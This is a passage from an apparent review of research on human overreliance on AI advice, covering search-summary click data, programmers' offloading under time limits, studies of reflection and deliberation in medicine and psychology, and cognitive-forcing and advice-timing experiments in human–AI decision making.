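People who scored higher on buckpassing were more likely to ask for ChatGPT's verdict, spent less time on its explanations and said they relied on it more. They therefore saw more AI answers but read less of the reasoning that might have exposed a bad one. People who scored higher on vigilance spent longer on the explanations. An experiment that shows everyone the AI's answer would miss the difference in who asks for it.

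Hypervigilance is the style closest to being rushed, and Mei and colleagues expected hypervigilant people to consult ChatGPT readily, read quickly and rely on it heavily. But their main findings concern only the other two styles. The experiment had no deadline, so it doesn't show how hurry affects people with any of these styles. In the theory behind the questionnaire, the styles are ways of coping with stress that everyone uses at times. If that is right, a deadline might make a normally vigilant person pass the buck.

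The time someone spends on an explanation is also only a rough guide to how well they judged it, because reading a persuasive but mistaken explanation carefully may leave them more convinced. Still, buckpassing may be worth measuring in timed experiments, because Swaroop and colleagues found that need for cognition and the main personality traits did little to predict who overrelied on AI.

### What people do after reading a search summary

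Browsing records avoid the problems of self-report because they show what people did. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let an app track their browsing during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary displayed at the top of the results.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
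|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The typical AI summary was 67 words long, which takes perhaps twenty seconds to read, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources. Reading three web pages takes several minutes. If people consider how long checking takes, they will seldom do it for an everyday question, and the people observed seldom did. But they also rarely clicked a result on pages without a summary, so AI summaries reduced a habit that was already uncommon.

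Searches that produce summaries tend to differ in kind from those that don't, which complicates the comparison between the columns. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website and will click, while someone who asks when the clocks change may read the date and leave, whether or not an AI summary appears. Some of the difference in clicks would therefore exist even if the summaries had no effect.

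Google raised a related objection, saying that the Pew study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and didn't represent search traffic, according to *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. Google has an obvious interest in disputing the study, but the point about differences between searches is fair.

Pew also had to infer who had seen a summary by running the searches again in April. A search that produced a summary then may not have produced one in March. Random mistakes of this sort would make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference in clicks could be larger than the recorded one.

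A bigger limitation is that a browsing record doesn't show whether the summary was right or whether the person believed it. Suppose 100 people read summaries and 99 leave without opening a cited source. If 90 of the summaries are correct, most of these people have saved time with little harm. If only 50 are correct, many have learned something false. The clicks would be the same in both cases. The record also doesn't show who was in a hurry, so researchers can't use it to link the lack of checking to time pressure.

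### Measuring reliance from recorded work

When people work with an AI for hours, there is no single answer to accept or reject, so Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to measure reliance by estimating how much work the AI had saved. They hired 40 experienced freelance programmers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Software recorded their keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens, and a program turned each recording into a list of steps, such as fixing a feature or writing a file.

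For every step that involved AI, the language model GPT-5.2 then estimated the steps that an average person would have needed without it. The score is the share of steps saved:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

where n is the number of steps the programmer took and m is the estimated number without AI. If someone took 150 steps and would have needed 200 without AI, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

The average score was 0.451 for programmers with one hour and 0.308 for those with four, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Programmers with one hour directly reused the AI's output in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four. They also rejected its output less often (15.6% against 22.8%) and used it less for planning. This is what one would expect if people cut back on checking and revising when their total time is limited.

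Programmers took an average of about 150 steps themselves in the one-hour sessions and 176 in the four-hour ones. The extra steps could lower the score even if people handed over just as much work, because they make the AI's share smaller. But combined with the average scores, these figures imply that the AI saved roughly 123 steps in the short sessions and 78 in the long ones, which suggests that the extra steps aren't the whole explanation.

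Padmakumar and colleagues assumed, on the basis of earlier research, that time pressure increases reliance. Rather than testing this, they treated the higher score in the one-hour group as evidence that their measure works. Using the same result to prove the assumption would be circular, particularly since the earlier research is more mixed than they suggest. The result is evidence about time pressure only to the extent that there are other reasons to trust the score, and there are some. For example, human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of the imagined steps as plausible, and the score changed little when the researchers used a different model to calculate it.

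Older measures gave less clear results. The share of the final code that came from AI was 15.2% for programmers given one hour and 5.2% for those given four, but it varied so much between people that the difference could be chance. The two groups rated their mental load almost identically, even though the one-hour group handed over more of the work.

The score depends on steps saved and not on whether the result works, so a high score doesn't mean that a programmer accepted bad code. Programmers with an hour to build an application may be able to finish only by handing over more of the work. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore compared the score with how well people could answer ten questions about their own program afterwards. Across all 40 programmers, the correlation between reliance and understanding (−0.145) was too weak to distinguish from chance. It became much stronger (−0.440) when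 the researchers left out a group who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their programs well, but removing people who don't fit a pattern will nearly always strengthen it.

That group had 11 people, five of whom said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. One described going back and forth with the model over a plan to avoid getting stuck in a single line of thought. By the score alone, these programmers look much like people who pasted in code they never read.

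## What psychology has found about slowing decisions, and when more thought hurts

In psychological and medical studies without AI, giving people more time has usually done little good by itself, although the programmers who had four hours relied less on AI than those who had one. People gain more when they have a specific task to do with the time, such as looking for evidence against their first answer. Even then, thinking for longer leaves less time for the next decision and sometimes makes a good answer worse.

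### Waits and deadlines

Bilancini and colleagues found that a one-minute wait before CRT-style puzzles had only a marginal advantage over no limit. They also report that the wait helped men but not women, but their regression gives little support for that difference, which is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compared waits with other ways of making people think. They gave 3,667 people five multiple-choice questions online, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some people couldn't submit an answer for 10 or 20 seconds, while others had a deadline, earned money for right answers, explained each answer or took a short training course first. The scores below are averages calculated from the published distributions, and the times are medians for all five questions.

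| Condition | Right answers (of 5) | Seconds on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.24 | about 90 |
| Answer within 5 seconds | 1.53 | 37 |
| Answer within 10 seconds | 1.65 | 44 |
| Wait at least 10 seconds | 2.22 | 100 |
| Wait at least 20 seconds | 2.29 | 139 |
| 20 pence per right answer | 2.53 | 105 |
| Explain each answer | 2.55 | 389 |
| Training beforehand | 3.17 | 127 |

The waits had no measurable benefit. The ten-second wait hardly constrained people, since those given no instruction took about 18 seconds per question anyway. The longer wait slowed people by roughly ten seconds per question, but they got no more questions right. Based on Bilancini and colleagues' result, a full minute might work better.

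The deadlines clearly lowered scores. Hurried people did worse than random guessing, which would have earned 1.75 points on average. That can happen only when the wrong answers are tempting, which is a reason not to expect such large losses on ordinary questions.

The training had the largest effect, at 0.58 standard deviations. People tried three problems that illustrate common biases, read explanations of the answers and wrote a summary of what they had learned. But they took the test minutes later, on similar puzzles, so the gain might not carry over to other work.

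Explaining each answer had a much smaller effect here (0.19) than in an earlier experiment with 1,748 people (0.47), reported in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020). Asking people to think for 20 seconds also failed in that experiment, though about a third of the time they answered before the time was up.

Having to give reasons can even make judgments worse. In an experiment by Wilson and Schooler (1991), students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated with expert tasters' ratings at 0.55 on average. For students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. These students may have given too much weight to qualities that are easy to put into words. This kind of deliberation can do the most harm when people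 can judge something well but can't say why.

### Telling doctors to slow down

Doctors diagnose under time pressure and a mistake can be serious, so many medical teachers have urged them to slow down. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tested that advice on 204 second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) in Canada. Each diagnosed 20 written cases on a computer. The researchers told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective.

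The quick group took 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right, while the reflective group took 89 seconds and got 45.0% right. Over the 20 cases, the reflective group spent almost seven more minutes and made 0.1 more correct diagnoses on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because participants were not randomly assigned to the groups. The quick group took part in 2010 and the reflective group in 2011.

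Residents in both groups took 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. But in *Thinking fast, thinking badly*, Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues found that wrong answers on the CRT came faster than right ones. The difference makes sense because CRT puzzles have a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately, whereas doctors often recognise a disease they know well at once and struggle with one they don't know. Neither result shows what would happen if the same person took longer over the same case or puzzle.

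The ICE Blog's *Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that doctors' accuracy did not change when experimenters interrupted their reasoning with trivia questions and calls over a loudspeaker. If slow, analytical thinking prevented most errors, the interruptions should have caused more of them.

This doesn't mean doctors can safely work at any speed, because the residents in Norman and colleagues' quick group had no deadline and still took over a minute per case. In an experiment by ALQahtani and colleagues (2016), junior doctors who kept hearing that they were behind schedule made more mistakes. The reminders may have made them anxious as well as hurried.

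Teaching doctors about cognitive biases has been similarly disappointing. In two studies by Sherbino and colleagues, students working in an emergency department made no fewer errors on written cases after a course on recognising biases. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors the mnemonic "SLOW" to use on cases designed to mislead them. *Diagnostic Reboot*, a later proposal for improving diagnosis, reports that the mnemonic made no difference to accuracy.

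Biases are hard to spot, even for people who study them. Zwaan and colleagues (2016) asked experts on diagnostic error to find biases in written accounts of doctors' reasoning. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when an otherwise identical account ended with a wrong diagnosis. Doctors don't know the outcome while they are deciding, so they can hardly rely on spotting biases to prevent a mistake.

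### Looking for what doesn't fit

Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues in Rotterdam have had more success with a procedure they call deliberate reflection. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, a doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each.

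Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is pneumonia. Fever and a cough support it, but a swollen calf doesn't fit, and the chest X-ray lacks the expected shadow. The calf points to a blood clot that has travelled to the lung, which the doctor might not have considered. An instruction to be careful would not have directed the doctor to that possibility.

In 2010, Mamede and colleagues used the reflection procedure to counteract availability bias. Residents first worked on some cases and then quickly diagnosed new ones, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had a different cause. The residents, especially the more experienced ones, tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis. Their accuracy improved when they went back over the same cases using the procedure.

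Everyone who reflected also saw the case a second time, and that alone might have helped. Another experiment, by Monteiro and colleagues (2015), makes this less likely. Residents could return to any case they had diagnosed quickly and change their answer, but were not told how to reconsider it. About half of the first diagnoses were wrong, but residents changed only 8% of these.

*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals. It estimated the average benefit of guided reflection at 0.38 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.52. If half of doctors would get a case right without reflection, an effect of that size means that very roughly 65% would get it right with reflection. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal,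 Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) pooled 26 studies of a wider range of tools and found only small improvements.

Guided reflection doesn't always work. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) concluded from earlier studies that it consistently helped, in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) then tested it on 186 medical students and found that neither a short nor a long version made their diagnoses more accurate, as they reported in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*.

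Prior knowledge probably explains part of this. In one of Mamede's experiments, careful analysis helped residents on complex cases but not simple ones, and students on simple cases but not complex ones. The residents could already solve the simple cases, and the students didn't know enough to solve the complex ones however long they thought. Norman (2024) goes further, arguing that diagnostic errors come from a lack of access to the right knowledge, not from a faulty way of thinking.

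Some evidence supports him. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, taught doctors which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. This made them less likely to be misled by a similar case they had seen recently, even though they were not told to slow down.

The medical experiment that most resembles receiving an AI's answer used referral letters, which often suggest a diagnosis. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of teaching methods in orthopaedics, describes a study of 79 residents who read cases with a referral diagnosis. When that diagnosis was misleading, reflection reduced how often residents confirmed it from 25.9% to 17.6%. The review also reports that reflection improved accuracy when the referral was right (62.0% against 49.1%). If so, reflection reduced both kinds of error, whereas general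 suspicion of referrals would have led residents to accept fewer wrong diagnoses but reject more right ones.

### Considering the opposite

Deliberate reflection requires doctors to look for evidence against their own view. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a simpler version of this step on supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Participants read one study suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Without special instructions, people on each side found more fault with the study they disagreed with, and afterwards held their original opinion more strongly.

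Participants who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result judged the two studies more evenly, and their opinions did not move further apart. Asking other participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, made no difference. They may well have tried to be fair, but biased reasoning feels fair to the person doing it.

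Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the idea to anchoring. They took a ten-year-old car to German mechanics and dealers and asked whether it was worth more or less than a suggested price, either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts then gave their own estimates, but half of them first had to give reasons against the suggested price.

| | After a suggestion of 2,800 marks | After a suggestion of 5,000 marks | Difference |
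|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Counterarguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Naming counterarguments removed about two-thirds of the effect among experts who had the car in front of them and could think of relevant objections, such as rust or a good engine. The technique could work even if the proposed explanation, selective accessibility, is wrong. But the experiment involved only 60 experts, and large replications are hard to find.

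Looking for one or two objections is probably better than looking for many. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to think of ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it hard and then considered the actual outcome more predictable than before. Asking for two did not have this effect. This supports the worry that someone who struggles to list ten flaws in an answer will trust it more.

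### Checklists and reminders

Checklists differ mainly in how specific they are. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) compared two checklists for diagnosis. The general one included questions about reasoning, such as whether the person had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking, and had no clear benefit. The specific one listed possible diagnoses for the patient's complaint and improved accuracy. A list can include a diagnosis the person would have missed, whereas someone answering a question about heuristics still has to think of that diagnosis themselves.

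The best-known medical checklist concerns actions more than reasoning. The surgical team uses it before and after an operation to confirm things like the patient's identity, allergies and the number of sponges. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. Neither study assigned hospitals at random. The Ontario hospitals had a lower death rate to begin with, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

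An accuracy prompt takes much less time. People rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before deciding which news headlines they would share online. The prompt may work by reminding them that they care about the truth, as it doesn't teach them anything about the headlines that follow. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 people, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10%. Someone who would have shared 30 out of 100 false headlines would share about 27 after a prompt.

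Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated one of these experiments with 1,583 people. They found no clear effect in the first round of data and a small one after adding a second round, and it seemed to fade within a few headlines. Accuracy prompts take so little effort that they are still worthwhile, but they can help only people who could already tell true from false and weren't thinking about it. They would do little for someone who believes a false claim.

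All of these techniques also interrupt people, and the interruption might be what helps. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that researchers who study stopping to think should acknowledge the role of an interruption instead of crediting a more elaborate feature that came with it. A fair test of considering the opposite therefore needs a comparison group that pauses for just as long without instructions. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, waiting alone did not help, which suggests that an interruption by itself contributes little, at least on puzzles.

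### When thinking turns into delay

Researchers can measure too much thinking, which people often call "paralysis", by recording how many decisions miss a deadline, how often people postpone a choice they could make now, and how long people keep thinking after their accuracy has stopped rising.

Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale, where a popular Sony CD player cost $99, well below the usual price. About a third (34%) said they would wait and learn more about other models rather than buy it. When the shop also offered a better Aiwa player for $169, another bargain, 46% chose to wait. Adding a good option made people less likely to buy anything, presumably because they now had to decide whether quality or price mattered more. When the second player was clearly inferior, only 24% chose to wait.

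Tversky and Shafir also offered students $5 to fill in a long questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. Perhaps having more time made the task easier to put off. Postponing can be sensible, since a shopper who waits may find something better. Here it looks more like a mistake, because most of those who never returned the questionnaire had presumably meant to.

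Having many options has a less certain effect. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of shoppers who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments on this "choice overload" and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied widely, and in some experiments people preferred more choice.

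Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) reanalysed research on choice overload and concluded that large sets of options put people off mainly when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they intend to choose rather than browse. They list time pressure as one thing that makes a task difficult. This gives some reason to expect a hurried person to stall when comparing several good answers, but not because of the number of answers alone.

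### Stopping at a good option

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people avoid endless comparison by satisficing, which means setting a standard, looking at options one at a time and taking the first that meets it. Someone who wants a flat under $1,500 a month within half an hour of work can take the third one they see if it qualifies, without knowing whether the tenth would have been better. People can lower the standard if nothing meets it for a while, much as they accept less confidence in an answer as time passes.

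People who satisfice, or settle for a good-enough option, give up some quality. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students looking for their first job. Those who habitually sought the best option got starting salaries about 20% higher than other students did, but they felt worse during the search and were less satisfied with the jobs they took.

Experts often go with the first workable option. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In about four-fifths of these, the commanders hadn't compared options. They recognised the type of situation, which brought a course of action to mind, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan or moved on to the next idea. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

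The commanders gave these accounts afterwards, and they may not have remembered every option they briefly considered. Johnson and Raab (2003) tested a similar idea more directly with 85 young handball players. The players watched video scenes that froze at a critical moment, immediately named the move they thought best, then listed other possible moves and chose one. The moves they thought of first were better on average than those they thought of later, so players who switched after listing more options often made their decision worse.

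Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that first ideas deserve this much trust only when the environment is regular enough to learn and people have had plenty of practice with clear feedback. A fire commander soon sees whether water is putting out the fire. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so they have less reason to trust a feeling that an answer is good enough.

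### The most right answers per hour

For a series of similar decisions, it is possible to calculate when further thought stops paying. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) did this for the drift-diffusion model, in which a higher threshold of evidence makes people slower but more accurate. If each right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the quantity to maximise is

points per second = accuracy / (time per decision + gap before the next one)

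For a given difficulty and gap, one threshold gives the highest rate. A person who aims for the greatest accuracy will set the threshold too high to achieve that rate.

Suppose someone answers questions with so many possible answers that a guess is nearly always wrong. They get 40% right after 5 seconds, 80% after 10 and 90% after 20. These figures are invented. The table shows their points per hour with a 10-second gap between questions, with a two-minute gap, and with a 10-second gap and a 3-point deduction for each wrong answer.

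| Time per question | Accuracy | 10-second gap | Two-minute gap | 10-second gap, errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 40% | 96 | 11.5 | −336 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 144 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 20 seconds | 90% | 108 | 23.1 | 72 |

With the 10-second gap, thinking for 10 seconds earns the most points of the three times. Taking 20 seconds gives more accurate answers but a quarter fewer points. With a two-minute gap, the extra 10 seconds hardly affects how many questions the person answers, so taking 20 seconds earns slightly more points. The best time changes from 10 to 20 seconds when the gap exceeds 70 seconds or, with the 10-second gap, when a wrong answer loses more than 1.5 points. A person checking invoices and one checking drug doses might therefore be right to work at different speeds, even if they learn the same amount from each second of thought.

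The calculation applies only to repeated decisions that compete for the same time. It is of little use for a single choice, such as whether to have an operation, when no similar decision follows. It also assumes that people know how quickly their accuracy rises, which they can learn only from feedback.

The model also implies that very hard questions deserve little time. If the evidence is so weak that a minute of thought barely improves on a guess, a person earns more by guessing and moving on. Many people would find that difficult, since a hard question seems to call for more effort.

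When Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested people on simple visual judgments with rewards for right answers, most were slower and more accurate than would have earned them the most reward. Some of this caution may be sensible. In the model, requiring slightly too much evidence before answering loses less reward than requiring too little by the same amount, so a person unsure of the best speed should err on the slow side. People may also dislike being wrong, even when a mistake carries no penalty.

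The techniques in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment compare differently on the same measure. People with no instruction gave about 1.5 right answers per minute, and those who explained each answer gave about 0.4. People who had taken the training also gave about 1.5 right answers per minute, with far fewer wrong ones. The training took about five minutes and is done once, whereas written explanations take time on every question.

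## Experiments that make people think before accepting an AI answer

Cognitive forcing came to AI research from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgments. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice, because explanations alone had not stopped people from accepting wrong answers. Their designs helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes but did not improve their decisions overall. Other researchers have tried making answers easier to check, changing when the advice appears, and slowing down the AI's replies.

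### Three ways to force some thinking

Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. In a quarter of the pictures, the simulated AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful participant could notice what was missing by comparing the list with the picture.

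One forcing design had people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait thirty seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison groups, people either had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with its stated confidence. The results below come from 199 people, each of whom tried two of the arrangements.

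| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong pick | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Designs that made people think before accepting the AI's answer more than tripled the share who picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The differences in overall accuracy between these designs and showing the AI's answer immediately are small enough to be due to chance.

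People must therefore have done worse when the AI was right, which offset most of their gain when it was wrong. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so the averages imply that people picked the right ingredient on about 72% of those when they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. Over 100 questions, forcing would add about five right picks where the AI was wrong and remove about four where it was right.

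If those rates held for other AIs, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time (19 / (19 + 5)). With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly four points. These estimates are rough, because the five-point loss could easily be off by several points and people might behave differently with a better AI. But Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on right answers, so it may do harm when the AI is usually right.

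The experiment can't show which design worked best. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences among the three, but on average only about 47 people tried each arrangement, so they could easily have missed a real difference. The effect of the wait is also hard to interpret, because the message shown during it said the AI was processing the image, which may have changed how capable the AI seemed.

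Before the analysis, the researchers excluded 49 people who had often tried to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate. This is a sensible way to deal with careless answers, but we can learn little from the results about the people who paid the least attention, who might need forcing most.

### Who gained, and who disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, these people got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

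The evidence that one group gained more than the other is weak, because the gap between their gains is only about 1.5 times its standard error. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other. Vasconcelos and colleagues later looked for a related pattern, in which the benefit of explanations would depend on a person's need for cognition, and didn't find it in their planned test.

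People in the experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but found the task no more difficult. They were slightly less keen to use these designs often (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), though both differences could be due to chance. The experiment is nonetheless well known for finding that people disliked the designs that helped them most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, repeats this claim.

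The stronger evidence of dislike is that people who trusted the AI less, or were less keen to use it, did better when it was wrong. This correlation would probably appear in any design, because people who distrust an AI have more reason to question it. However, among people with a high need for cognition, who seemed to gain most from forcing, trust and willingness to use the system were both reliably lower with it.

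### Making answers cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that people need to be forced to think. They argue that people check an AI's answer when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves, and that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them was about as hard as solving the original problem. Across their five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

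In the first study, some people saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw the path highlighted on the maze. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side. It made no clear difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It also didn't help in the medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to.

The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People had to trace these through the maze themselves, and they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path. The directions were no better than having no explanation. Both kinds of explanation contained the same information, so this is good evidence that the effort of checking affects whether people accept wrong answers.

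In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version, and together they had about 45 chances to do so. The fourth study raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, which also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts.

These results support the theory, but mazes are an unusually favorable test of it because few AI answers are as easy to check as a route through a maze. If an AI gives the wrong date for a treaty and adds a plausible paragraph about the negotiations, the reader still has to check another source, however clear the paragraph is.

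The two approaches are also compatible. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing changes how much effort people save by accepting an answer without thought, because they have to make some effort anyway. A forced pause of thirty seconds might be enough to find an error with a highlighted path, but with the treaty paragraph it might only make the text more familiar.

### Leaving some of the reasoning to the user

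A partial explanation shows some of the AI's reasoning and leaves the rest for the user to work out. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which reports two studies, of 264 and 210 people. Partial explanations did better than no explanation but no better than full ones, so they seem a poor choice when a full explanation is available and people are short of time, unless learning to solve the problem is part of the aim.

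An AI can also ask questions instead of giving reasons. Danry and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive subjects were logically sound. Some people saw the AI explain a flaw, and others saw it raise the same point as a question. For a statement like "Crime fell after the new law passed, so the law reduced crime," the AI might ask whether crime could have fallen for another reason. The questions helped people spot flawed statements more than the explanations did. But the AI was always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether questions protect people from its mistakes. A leading question based on a false idea might mislead people just as effectively.

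In a small study, Reicherts and colleagues (2025) compared an AI that commented on investment plans people had explained to it with one that simply recommended investments. The comments fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. The commenting approach shares a weakness with forcing, because people have to do some reasoning before they get any help.

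### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

In the experiment on meals, the researchers combined the results of three designs, including one in which people asked to see the AI's suggestion. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested that design separately. In its first experiment, 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. An AI that was right about 92.5% of the time gave its verdict either with every pair or only when people pressed a key.

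People asked for the AI's verdict on 26.5% of the pairs, and were more likely to follow it when they had asked than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure and had little reason to resist the answer. Having to ask did not improve overall accuracy. People did slightly worse when the AI was right, because they sometimes missed good advice, and slightly better when it was wrong, though the improvement could be due to chance.

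A second experiment showed everyone the AI's verdict but let some people request a score for how similar the faces were. People who requested the score followed the AI less often, even when it was right. They seem to have requested it because they already doubted the verdict. So an on-demand button can attract people who want an answer or people who want to challenge one, depending on what it shows.

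In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's only if the two differed. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. That describes the cases where people saw a disagreement, but counting every pair of answers, including those that matched, gives the opposite result for this design. The figures below come from their breakdown of all the decisions.

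| | Verdict shown with every pair | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer differed from the AI when it was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

When people made the same mistake as the AI, there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. This happened on about 26% of the pairs the AI got wrong. On most of the rest, people kept their own correct answer, but they gave it up in about 16% of cases. The design worked better when the AI was right because people who had made a mistake got a warning and another chance.

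The overall difference in accuracy could be due to chance. If it is real, the design would suit work in which people and the AI tend to make different mistakes. It would be a poor choice where they tend to miss the same cases, because nobody would look at those cases twice. It also requires an independent first answer every time, even though people needed a second decision on only about 15% of the pairs.

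Other experiments on the timing of advice don't point to one best order. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, AI advice helped people spot deepfakes just as much when it came during their first evaluation as when it came after. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that teams made better predictions when advice came earlier, because they adopted it more readily. But these teams also put less effort into working out the problem together, which would matter if they later had to make similar predictions without the algorithm.

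### When the AI itself is slow

A designer can also delay an AI's reply without asking the user to do anything. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. They suggest that a delay may be worthwhile in important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole.

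This seems to conflict with seven studies in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020). In one, people rated sales predictions on a seven-point scale. They rated an algorithm's quick predictions at 4.91 and its slow ones at 4.69, but a human colleague's quick predictions at 3.34 and slow ones at 4.85. Most people thought predicting sales was hard for a person but easy for an algorithm, so they saw a slow colleague as thorough and a slow algorithm as struggling.

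The penalty for slow algorithms was small in that study but grew with experience. In another, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, scoring slow predictions 0.44 points lower than quick ones on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the last. But when the researchers described a prediction as difficult because little information was available, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones.

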